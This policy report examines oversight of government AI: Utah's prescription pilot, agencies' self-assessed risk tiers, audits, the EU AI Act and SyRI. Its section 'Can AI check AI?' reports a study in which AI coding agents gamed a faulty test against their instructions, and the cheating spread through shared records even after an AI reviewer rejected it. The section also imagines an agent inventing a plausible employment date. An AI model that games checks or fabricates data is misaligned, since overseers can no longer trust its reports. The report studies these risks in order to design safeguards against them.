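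Before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, the state should require evidence that they independently reach the same decisions as the AI, drawn from enough cases and showing how serious the disagreements are. If doctors see the AI's recommendation first, a 95% agreement rate may partly measure their deference. A small sample can also mislead, because 95 agreements in 100 could come from a system whose true agreement rate is only 90%. The seriousness of each disagreement matters even more. The renewal pilot sensibly scores disagreements for risk, since a dispute over the strength of an acne cream is trivial compared with a missed drug interaction.

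The AI also has to recognise hard stops, and a record of no misses can mean very little if few patients had one. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI caught all ten, it could still miss a quarter of such cases in the long run. Testers should therefore send it many simulated patients with each condition that should trigger a hard stop. Finally, a doctor who finds an error a week later must still be able to prevent serious harm, which is usually possible with acne cream but much less often with blood thinners.

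Before moving from full retrospective review to sampling, the state should look at what happened to patients, including side effects and how often pharmacists or patients asked for a doctor. It should also set a minimum number of cases for the monthly audit, since 10% of 200 prescriptions is only 20.

A benefits agency could loosen its oversight in the same way, but it would lack two of Utah's safeguards. Utah's patients choose to take part and can ask for a doctor at any time, whereas benefits claimants have no alternative. Utah also doesn't save money when a company needs fewer doctors. A benefits agency would save money by loosening its own oversight, so someone outside the programme should approve each step. Responsibility should also be settled in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars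 Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

### Proving that oversight works before adoption

Utah gathers much of its evidence on real patients, while Green would have agencies gather more of it before they adopt a system. Under this proposal, which Green calls institutional oversight, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in writing, and the public or an elected body must then approve the justification.

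The agency begins by checking whether the use crosses a "red line" that no amount of accuracy or supervision could excuse. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. If the use is permissible, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for that task. Being trustworthy requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, as well as openness about the code and training data. The answers suggest who should decide:

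| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **Trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people |

Where people have the main role in the table, the tool may assist them only if research shows it improves their decisions. Green also warns that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the tool is trustworthy and little discretion is needed. So Green, a well-known critic of human oversight policies, would let a proven tool decide simple claims largely by itself.

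If the agency does rely on reviewers, it has to show that they can do the job. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, to find obvious problems, and then with the staff who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the staff after launch. Regulators should assume that oversight doesn't work until there is evidence that it does.

This part of the proposal would take less staff time than it sounds. Twenty officials could each review 50 past claims with carefully checked answers, including ten for which the tool's output was wrong. At ten minutes a claim, that would take about 167 hours and give the agency a usable estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add. Officials may be more careful in an experiment than in routine work, so the agency would still need planted cases later. It would also have to repeat the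 experiment after major updates.

The value of requiring public approval is harder to assess. Green suggests that cities follow an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as they do for new regulations. Leaders would then have to defend a system before it hurts anyone, and would find it harder to blame a junior official afterwards. But a majority may approve a harsh fraud tool that mostly affects an unpopular minority, or reject a good system, as Flint did when it gave up its model for finding bad pipes. So public approval can supplement legal limits and tests, but it can't replace them.

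### Can AI check AI?

An AI reviewer could read all two million files without tiring. Agencies and companies short of staff will find this attractive, and Doctronic's agreement already provides for a language model to review every conversation with a patient.

The best recent evidence on the idea is mixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

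In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then went into a record that another agent could read, nearly always labeled as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, presumably in part because the record showed other agents how to pass the test.

Cheating was much more common when an automated check had approved it. In a team experiment where the check labelled the work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that it had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Withdrawing the approval helped only partly, as copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the approval and penalised the cheat. After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the record already showed the cheat as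 accepted, compared with 20% if the record had no label on it.

These results don't show how often agents in a benefits office would cheat, because all the tasks involved programming and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The choice of model also matters a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But if a benefits claim can't go forward without an employment date, an agent might fill in a plausible one, and other agents that read the file might learn to do the same.

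Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and getting warnings to the team before that point. An agency should probably also keep rejected work out of any record that other agents use, although Vaid hasn't tested whether this stops the copying. Staff would still need access to the rejected work, because a run of similar rejections may be the first sign of a problem.

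The AI reviewer needs testing like any human reviewer, with planted errors and planted correct decisions. It should preferably use a different model from the tool it checks, since two copies of the same model are more likely to misread a document in the same way. It should refer doubtful decisions to staff instead of changing them itself, so that a person with authority answers for the result.

A good AI reviewer makes the staffing problem much more manageable. If the tool gets 2% of two million decisions wrong, and the reviewer flags 90% of those errors and 1% of the correct decisions, staff will receive 55,600 cases, about 65% of them wrong. Checking these for ten minutes each would take about six people instead of 208, and their reviews would be far more likely to help because there would be so many real errors to find. The AI reviewer would miss another 4,000 wrong decisions. Staff would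 have to sample the decisions it had passed to find out about those, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about six of them.

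## How reliable are agencies' assessments of their own systems?

Most of these safeguards become mandatory only after someone assigns the tool to a higher risk tier. In Canada and the United States, the agency that wants to use the tool usually chooses the tier and then reports on whether it has met the requirements. Reviews of these reports have mostly found gaps. An agency's statement that it has no high-risk systems is especially weak evidence that it has none.

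### Why governments use self-assessment

Agencies know things about their systems that a central office doesn't. Whether a fraud score is high-impact depends on how staff use it, for example whether they hold up the payment and whether they open the file. Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told the news site CalMatters that even when his department has an agency's contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

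Central offices are also small. If a central US team spent two working days reviewing each of the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory, the work would take one person about 33 years, or a team of ten more than three years. Many of the systems would have changed by then.

Answering an assessment's questions can also improve a system while it is still easy to change. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Canadian officials suggest that impact assessments get better when lawyers and subject experts work on them with IT staff, who often used to complete them alone. A lawyer who has to describe how a claimant can appeal may discover that there is no way to appeal. The officials' view is plausible, though it is an impression rather than a measured effect. An inspector who arrives after the launch can't provide the same benefit.

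These are good reasons for an agency to make the first assessment, but not for leaving that assessment unchecked.

### Why an agency may choose too low a tier

Putting a system in a higher risk tier creates more work for the agency and delays the launch. Suppose an agency expects its fraud tool to save $500,000 a month, and the testing and paperwork for the higher tier would take six months. The manager who promised the savings would see the lower tier as a gain of $3 million. If the lower tier was the wrong choice, the harm would come later and fall mostly on claimants. Even an honest manager could make this mistake, because people who hope a rule doesn't apply to them tend to be convinced by arguments that it doesn't.

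The definitions leave plenty of room for such arguments, as the American "principal basis" test shows. An agency may also be unable to classify an AI feature because it doesn't know the feature is there. DataGuidance, summarising a Dutch audit, notes that many IT systems now contain a substantial AI element, so organisations may buy AI without knowing it.

Agencies also seldom face a penalty for choosing too low a risk tier. At worst, they usually have to correct the entry after a journalist or auditor notices, whereas choosing too high a tier immediately requires extra staff time.

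### California's two inventories

California has come closest to testing self-assessment, though unintentionally. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or propose to buy. The law's definition is broader than the federal one because it covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, even if they aren't a principal basis for the decision.

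The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies about high-risk automated decision systems for its first inventory, and no agency reported using one. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) gives the number of replies as 198 in one place and 197 in another.

CalMatters doubted the claim that the state used no consequential algorithms. The corrections department was scoring most people in prison for their risk of reoffending, partly with a commercial tool, COMPAS. The employment department had used tools from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the Christmas holidays of 2020 it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department refused to say whether it still used the tools. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms would cost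 hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that the state was using them.

The next inventory was different. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, the department surveyed 182 agencies for 2025, a smaller number largely because it now counted the state university's campuses as one agency. It received 175 responses and excused the other seven agencies, most of which no longer existed, fell outside the law or were covered by another agency's response. It also interviewed the agencies that reported a high-risk system. Four agencies ended up on the list, with six systems in use:

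- COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to recommend rehabilitation programmes
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release
- a tool that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in the state university's remote exams
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written student work
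- the Thomson Reuters fraud tool for unemployment claims

The inventory also includes a system in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned trial of a chatbot for screening job applications.

Some of the six had been in use for years. The corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, and its first answer was therefore wrong by its own later classification. The employment department's first answer is harder to judge because the department wouldn't say what it was using at the time. The law names six areas of life that a high-risk decision may affect, such as housing and criminal justice, but unemployment benefits aren't among them. The word "including" before the list means that other areas count too, but an official who took the list as complete could honestly have answered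 "none".

The two inventories show that a total can be badly wrong despite a broad legal definition and a 97% reply rate. They don't show why the answers changed. KPBS reports that the technology department credits its closer questioning, but the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported something. The interviews may have uncovered more systems at those agencies, but they can't explain why the corrections department came forward, which may have had more to do with press coverage.

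They also don't show that the list is now complete. If ten agencies reported a system at some point and six of them withdrew, about 165 reported nothing. The department's account doesn't describe any interviews with those agencies. Its method was good at removing systems that didn't belong on the list but poor at finding missing ones. The department could have interviewed a random sample of the agencies that answered "none". If eight of the 165 had an unreported system, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 81% of the time.

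The six agencies that withdrew had reported seven systems, most of them clearly harmless. The transport department had listed two tools for broad traffic research. The state's stem cell agency had listed a cybersecurity product, although the law excludes firewalls and antivirus software. Confusion probably explains the reporting errors at least as much as concealment does, since some agencies reported their security software while another left out its recidivism scores.

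### Answers about safeguards

Putting a system on the list doesn't guarantee useful information about it. When asked about audits for bias, California's employment department said that it performs internal reviews and that if it detected any bias, it would analyse the impact and correct it. It didn't say whether anyone has compared false alarms between groups of claimants. For research supporting COMPAS, the corrections department cited a RAND report that, by its own description, covers risk assessment tools in general and doesn't directly compare specific ones. The technology department still concluded that each agency had measures to mitigate the risks.

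Other answers reveal weaknesses in oversight, perhaps unintentionally. People with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment can't join the state's community reentry programmes and face stricter parole supervision. Yet the corrections department states that it cannot change an automated score, and anyone who wants to appeal must go to the county that reported their criminal history. Under the tests of real involvement described earlier, an official who can't change the score or depart from its consequences has no authority. Because the department had to fill in the form, lawyers and legislators can now ask about this, so self-reporting is useful even when nobody checks the answers.

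### The Dutch audit

California's case involves a few agencies and a handful of systems. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, asked 70 organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had been terminated. DutchNews (2024) puts the number in regular use at 120.

The organisations admitted that they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Yet they classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", so they must have labelled at least some before assessing them. One organisation, quoted in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), admitted doing this. It had sorted its systems by rough type for the time being and said "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems"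 later.

Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the public register of algorithms, which the government introduced after the childcare benefits scandal. The 433 include experiments and discarded systems, so the register may have covered a larger share of the systems in regular use. But that share would be less than one in five even if every registered system was in regular use.

The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office went further, telling a Dutch broadcaster that "there is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". The audit supports only the weaker claim, because its findings rest on what organisations reported, with in-depth interviews at 11 of them, and the auditors didn't reclassify the systems to see how many labels were too low. The European duties for high-risk systems also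 weren't in force yet, so organisations broke no rule by using provisional labels.

The organisations often couldn't assess performance either. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. Surprisingly, they reported that 58% of the systems they had dropped had performed as expected or better. An agency that can't tell whether its tool works probably can't reliably judge whom the tool might harm.

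### The American deadline of April 2026

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. They had a year's notice, and largely similar rules had existed since March 2024. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their AI inventories.

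| Agency | What it did | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details | Nothing reported |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Removed uses that didn't meet the requirements | Independent review and finished monitoring plans for its one high-impact use |
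| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact | No reply to FedScoop |

The deadline clearly had some effect, since Veterans Affairs took systems out of use, which is a bigger step than editing a spreadsheet. But NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

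Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. When a department misses a deadline for publishing information, outsiders can't tell whether it has skipped the safeguards.

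The consolidated federal inventory has the same problem on a larger scale. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds no information about testing before deployment in OMB's file for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems, or 71.5%. OMB's reporting instructions require agencies to answer those questions only for fully deployed high-impact systems, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial, so the 71.5% is not a failure rate.

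In the completed answers, agencies reported that they had finished testing 45 systems and were still working on 82. Only 16 systems had an established way to appeal. Agencies were working on one for 78 systems and considered appeals inapplicable to 34. Agencies first published these inventories in January 2026, before the deadline, so some of the unfinished work was still permissible, but many of these systems were probably already in use.

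The share of systems that agencies call high-impact also varies widely. Veterans Affairs applies the label to 215 of its 367 uses (59%), and Health and Human Services to two of 447 (less than 0.5%). Some difference is reasonable, because Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals while Health and Human Services does a lot of research and funds other organisations' work. But two is surprisingly low given that Health and Human Services also runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

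Agencies also declared 110 systems not to be high-impact even though they fall under OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. That is about one for every four systems they did call high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

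Friedler's question would leave less room for argument, though it would also cover many trivial tools. California already has a definition of roughly that kind, and its agencies still reported nothing in the first year, so a clearer definition helps only if someone checks how agencies apply it.

### Telling honest reclassification from avoidance

Moving a system to a lower tier can be the right decision. If an agency labelled its office software high-impact out of caution, correcting the label frees its testers to work on systems that could hurt someone. The two Copilot tools at the Department of Energy may well be an example, since general office software doesn't belong in the higher tier unless staff use it for something consequential. But the department gave FedScoop no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it checked how staff were using the tools.

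The most convincing reclassifications follow a change in the system or its use. One system withdrawn from California's list was a camera system at the state science centre. The centre confirmed that the relevant AI features were switched off and that it had no plans to enable them. An outsider could verify this quickly. The same goes for a system that Veterans Affairs has retired, if staff have stopped using it.

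If only the label has changed, the agency's reasons matter more. California's transport department said its traffic tools inform broad research and don't lead to decisions about any individual. That reason is specific to the tools and would be easy to disprove if false. The state's Department of Rehabilitation, which helps disabled people find work, withdrew its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system, saying it used "only compilations of data", which the law excludes. That may be true, but the system's name suggests otherwise, and a reader can't tell from the short statement. The technology department accepted both explanations.

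Many officials first read the definition of a high-risk system carefully when a deadline arrives, so relabelling a system that week is not strong evidence of bad faith. The direction of changes over time may be more revealing. An agency that is honestly correcting mistakes should move some systems to a higher-risk tier, unless it initially labelled nearly everything high-risk. It should also treat similar tools alike. If it labels one résumé-ranking tool high-impact but not another, it should be able to point to a difference in how staff use them.

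This evidence can't settle the status of the 110 American systems as a group. Some are surely harmless tools that fell into a listed category by accident, and others probably have more influence than the agency estimated. The phrase "not the principal basis" could describe either kind. To tell them apart, someone would have to watch how officials use the output, or compare their decisions with and without it.

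### Uses that never reach an inventory

An agency can also fail to report anything. In May 2026 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had not published its first AI inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. The agency had several AI projects before it paused all its AI use in March 2025. Its officials couldn't determine why the earlier inventories were missing, and blamed poor documentation and staff turnover. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for reporting, and the agency agreed.

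Nothing in GAO's summary suggests that the agency was hiding anything. It seems to have lost track of the task, and no definition of high-impact AI would have prevented that. Such failures also have light consequences, since years of missing reports led to only a recommendation. OMB now requires agencies that use no AI to post a notice saying so, which should make a missing inventory easier to notice.

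Commercial products create a gap in agencies' assessments that even a diligent agency may struggle to close. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, sorting email, transcribing interviews and summarising long reports. This is sensible, because a list of every email that a chatbot helped to write would be useless. But many employees have access to these tools. Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy director, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the major federal agencies had reported giving at least one chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

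A high-impact use still needs its own entry, but the official who compiles the inventory can list it only after learning about it from the employees, their managers or the chatbot's logs. If 30 of the 10,000 employees base decisions on the chatbot's summaries of claimants' medical records and nobody notices, the agency will truthfully report that its staff use a chatbot to summarise documents, but it will omit this high-impact use.

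California's inventory has a similar gap. KPBS notes that the inventory leaves out both Poppy, an assistant for state employees that uses commercial language models, and the state university's contract for ChatGPT. Neither is obviously a high-risk decision system, but staff could use either as one.

### Published records in Canada and the UK

Canadian departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. In August 2025 the Government of Canada released one on the passport programme's use of facial recognition. The immigration department accounts for nearly half of the published assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum. In November 2025 the government announced a register of more than 400 AI systems (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), which outsiders can compare with the assessments.

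Most of the registered systems probably don't need an assessment, however. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies only to systems in production that make or support administrative decisions about clients. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register and found that only 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production and 86% were for internal use. Internal use doesn't by itself exempt a system from the directive, because an internal tool can still affect clients, for example by helping employees decide which benefit claims to recalculate.

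It is therefore unclear how many assessments are missing, if any. The register doesn't show this, because the fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's developer, users and data sources, but not its impact level or whether the department has assessed it. Linking each entry to the published assessment, or to a sentence explaining why none is needed, would largely solve the problem. The government could add these links in the next version of the register. It consulted the public on that version in early 2026 and planned to publish the results that autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. Some of the older gaps may also have been lawful, because existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive (*SCITUS*, 2026).

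Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the others presumably use no AI, but their absence doesn't show whether they checked. Das and colleagues also found that many entries describe gains in speed or productivity without mentioning errors or limits, even for tasks such as classifying documents, where some errors are inevitable.

In the UK, public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish records of how and why they use algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government introduced the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making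 the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). That leaves about six from the first two and a half years, which suggests that few agencies will describe their systems publicly until they have to.

The number has more than doubled since. *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, an independent compilation, contains 136 from 73 public bodies. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year, and it reportedly did. The promise didn't extend to the departments' associated public bodies, although the standard now covers many of them. The promise also relied on the departments' own lists, so a department that had overlooked a tool in March could meet the target without publishing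 a record of it.

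## What do outside checks add, and where do they fall short?

Outsiders can test what an agency says about its own AI. But most people who review a system before launch have no power to stop it, and those with that power often get involved only after it has been running for years. The table lists seven kinds of check, starting with the one closest to the agency.

| Check | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer can see | When | Can it stop a system? |
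|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues outside the project | The agency | The impact assessment and whatever else the agency shares | Before launch | Usually not |
| Canada's peer review | The department | Assessment, test results, data and, where possible, the model | Before launch | No |
| Central approval | The government | What the agency submits | Before launch | Yes |
| Audit office or inspector general | The audit body, often at the legislature's request | Internal files and staff | Mostly after launch | No |
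| Regulator | The law | Documents and data, and sometimes source code | Mostly after launch | Yes |
| Court | The law, once somebody sues | The evidence the parties produce | Often years after launch | Yes |
| Journalists | They choose themselves | Public records, leaks and what the agency agrees to share | Mostly after launch | Only through publicity |

### Reviewers close to the agency

US agencies must have a colleague from outside the project review each high-impact system. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, one central official organises these reviews. The IRS's AI policy also lets this official overrule a manager who decides that a use on the presumed high-impact list isn't high-impact. This power is useful because the official hasn't promised anyone savings from the project. But the official can also let pilots go ahead without some of the safeguards, and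 works for the leaders who want the tools.

The Government of Canada's peer review guide requires at least one expert reviewer for systems at impact Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. Reviewers can be officials from elsewhere in government, academics, civil society researchers or consultants. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review, and the department must publish the full report or a plain-language summary before launching the system.

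The reviewer starts with the department's questionnaire and, if the answers don't match the evidence, should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The fraud tool with 95 risk points, for example, needs 62 mitigation points to drop to Level II. If the department claims exactly 62 and the reviewer finds that it hasn't earned one of them, the tool returns to Level III. But Level I tools need no reviewer, so the most serious underscoring, which wrongly places a tool at Level I, is the least likely to be found.

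The department picks the reviewer, may pay them, and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. If it publishes only a summary, it writes the summary itself in consultation with the reviewer, who has to keep the review process confidential. The published summary could therefore understate the reviewer's criticisms. To protect reviewers' independence, the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns departments about reviewing each other's systems. It would be more effective for the Treasury Board Secretariat to choose the reviewers and publish their full reports, leaving out only what has to stay secret.

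Under the 2023 version of the directive, a Level IV system needs approval from Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before it can operate. This is the only level at which someone outside the department makes the decision, and few systems are likely to score that high. For all other systems, the central offices in Canada and the US mostly receive documents rather than approve launches.

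### What auditors found

Audit offices can read an agency's internal files and question its staff, and the agency doesn't choose the auditors. US departments also have inspectors general, who report to both Congress and the head of the department. Their independence is limited because the president can dismiss many of them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined individual systems closely. The auditors first had to develop a set of basic requirements because the government had none. Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. One assesses whether people are medically fit to drive, another matches traffic fines to number plates, and the third checks benefit payments.

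The other six failed for different reasons. The systems for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid to businesses had weak IT controls, which could let someone corrupt the data or see it without permission. The police didn't check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely. The office for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photographs, and couldn't verify that it did so correctly. If the algorithm had rejected photographs of darker-skinned people more often, the office might not have known.

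The auditors chose algorithms with a large impact or a high risk, so six out of nine isn't an estimate for the whole Dutch government. But failure matters most in those systems. The result is also stronger evidence than the same body's 2024 study, which relied on what organisations reported about themselves.

An audit in Australia found that ordinary management steps were missing at the national tax office. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in use, and that 74% of them, about 32, lacked the completed ethics assessment that the tax office's own rules required. The tax office had put 14 of the models into use since July 2023, and the auditors found no evidence of ongoing monitoring for any of those 14. The tax office also had no clearly defined arrangements for approving a model. In its reply, it described itself as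 "a leading agency of data governance".

The auditors examined how the tax office managed its models, but not how the models affected taxpayers. The auditor-general acknowledged that her office was still developing the ability to do more technical audits. A missing ethics assessment is a good reason to examine a model, but whether an assessment was completed doesn't show whether the model has harmed anyone.

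### Finding what the inventory leaves out

An auditor can also look for systems that an agency has left out of its AI inventory. For its March 2026 report on the IRS, GAO read internal documents and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing. It found that the IRS had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases but hadn't entered them in the inventory. The IRS also took more than two and a half years after work began to list a system used to look for employees who might misuse their access.

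GAO's figures also suggest that a first inventory can omit most of the uses that are later counted. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022, but it had already begun at least 43 others that it didn't add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials blamed part of the delay on changing rules about what to include. That is plausible, since the government required agencies to list all regression models in 2023 but not in 2024.

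By June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory contained 126 active AI uses. The public couldn't have seen 65 of them, because the agency had marked them as sensitive or as research exempt from reporting. This can be justified, since publishing exactly how the IRS selects tax returns for audit could help people evade tax. But journalists and claimants can't challenge a system they don't know about, so outside scrutiny of these uses falls almost entirely to auditors with access to the internal inventory.

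However, auditors are slow. GAO worked on the report from April 2024 to March 2026, and its inventory figures were nine months old when it published them. By that September, Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and hadn't yet assessed the risks of some. Part of the difference may come from how the uses were counted, but an audit that takes two years will often describe an agency that has since changed.

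The IRS had also lost many of the people who could have fixed the problems. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time had left during the 2025 staff cuts. That unit, which produces the agency's AI inventory, also appears in a September 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS watchdog.

Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that staff told TIGTA they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI. For four of the five cases TIGTA describes, they had no documents about the testing. The unit's managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but hadn't made them a priority. The checks may well have happened, but without records an outside reviewer has to rely on the staff's assessment of their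 own work.

The IRS promised to finish impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI uses it had already deployed. That is about seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply, get a waiver or stop using the AI.

### Recommendations that don't bind

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and the Australian tax office agreed with all seven it received. An agency risks very little by agreeing, because neither audit office can order it to do anything or switch off a model. The Australian tax office planned to have organisation-wide monitoring of its models in place by December 2026, nearly two years after the audit and more than three years after it began using some of the models.

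TIGTA (2024) recommended that the IRS set up its new AI governance faster, and that it use network traffic logs to find which outside AI tools employees were visiting and then block further access. Checking the logs is a practical way to find uses that would never reach an inventory. The IRS agreed with both recommendations, but an undated entry for the report on a federal oversight website lists both as open.

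GAO had already found that the IRS hadn't finished documenting models that help select tax returns for audit, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. These may not be the models TIGTA examined, but the finding suggests that correcting one project's files doesn't change how an agency keeps records.

The problem extends beyond tax. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department's progress but found 20 areas where its AI governance had to improve.

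Audits can have an effect when a politician takes up their findings. After the Dutch audit, the state secretary for digital government acted immediately. The police and the migration service were less receptive. The Netherlands Court of Audit called their response "particularly worrying" but could only ask the minister to press them.

Legislatures could give auditors more influence without letting them run agencies. For example, a law could give an agency 90 days to produce an impact assessment or suspend the system if an auditor finds that a high-impact system doesn't have one. The auditor would only establish a fact, and the law would determine the consequence. This wouldn't work as well for findings that need judgment, such as whether an agency has tested for bias thoroughly enough.

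### Regulators and the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, data protection regulators can demand information, enter an organisation's premises and ban it from processing data. The Dutch regulator used its powers in the childcare benefits scandal, but it ruled in 2020, seven years after the tax authority had built its risk model. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A fine like this moves money from one part of the state to another, so it probably deters a government less than a ban would.

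The EU AI Act also gives a second group of regulators, the market surveillance authorities, the power to inspect AI systems. For high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control and justice, the regulator will generally be a data protection authority. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. A provider therefore can't refuse an inspection by calling its model a trade secret, although the authority must keep the information confidential.

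If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can order the company or agency to correct, withdraw or recall it. If they don't act in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system. Article 80 also lets the authority challenge a provider's classification. Suppose a vendor sells a benefits office a tool that summarises claimants' files and says the tool only does preparatory work, which would exempt it from the high-risk duties. The authority can evaluate the tool, find that it is high-risk and make the vendor comply. It can also fine a vendor that deliberately misclassified a tool to avoid the rules.

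The authority's review is an outside check on risk tiers that the American and Canadian schemes mostly lack, but the authority needs a reason to look. Anyone can complain to it, yet claimants may not know that the tool exists, because an agency's duty to tell people about a high-risk system doesn't apply if the vendor has classified the system as not high-risk.

As adopted in 2024, Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, demand the documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need it for their work. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. This helps because an equality body may understand discrimination well but have nobody who can test a model. In 2025 the European Commission proposed sending the bodies' document requests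 through the market surveillance authority, which would spare agencies duplicate requests but make the bodies depend on how quickly another regulator acts.

In 2026 most of this was still theoretical, because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties and several member states had still not appointed their authorities, which were due by August 2025. The Act requires the authorities to have enough staff who understand AI, data and fundamental rights, but they will compete for those people with the agencies and companies they inspect. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

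### How a court ended SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was meant to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Legislation from 2014 let public bodies combine data on work, taxes, benefits, housing, education, debts and much else. A central organisation replaced people's names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The social affairs ministry then analysed the cases the model picked out and could issue a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating. The state didn't automatically tell people about these reports.

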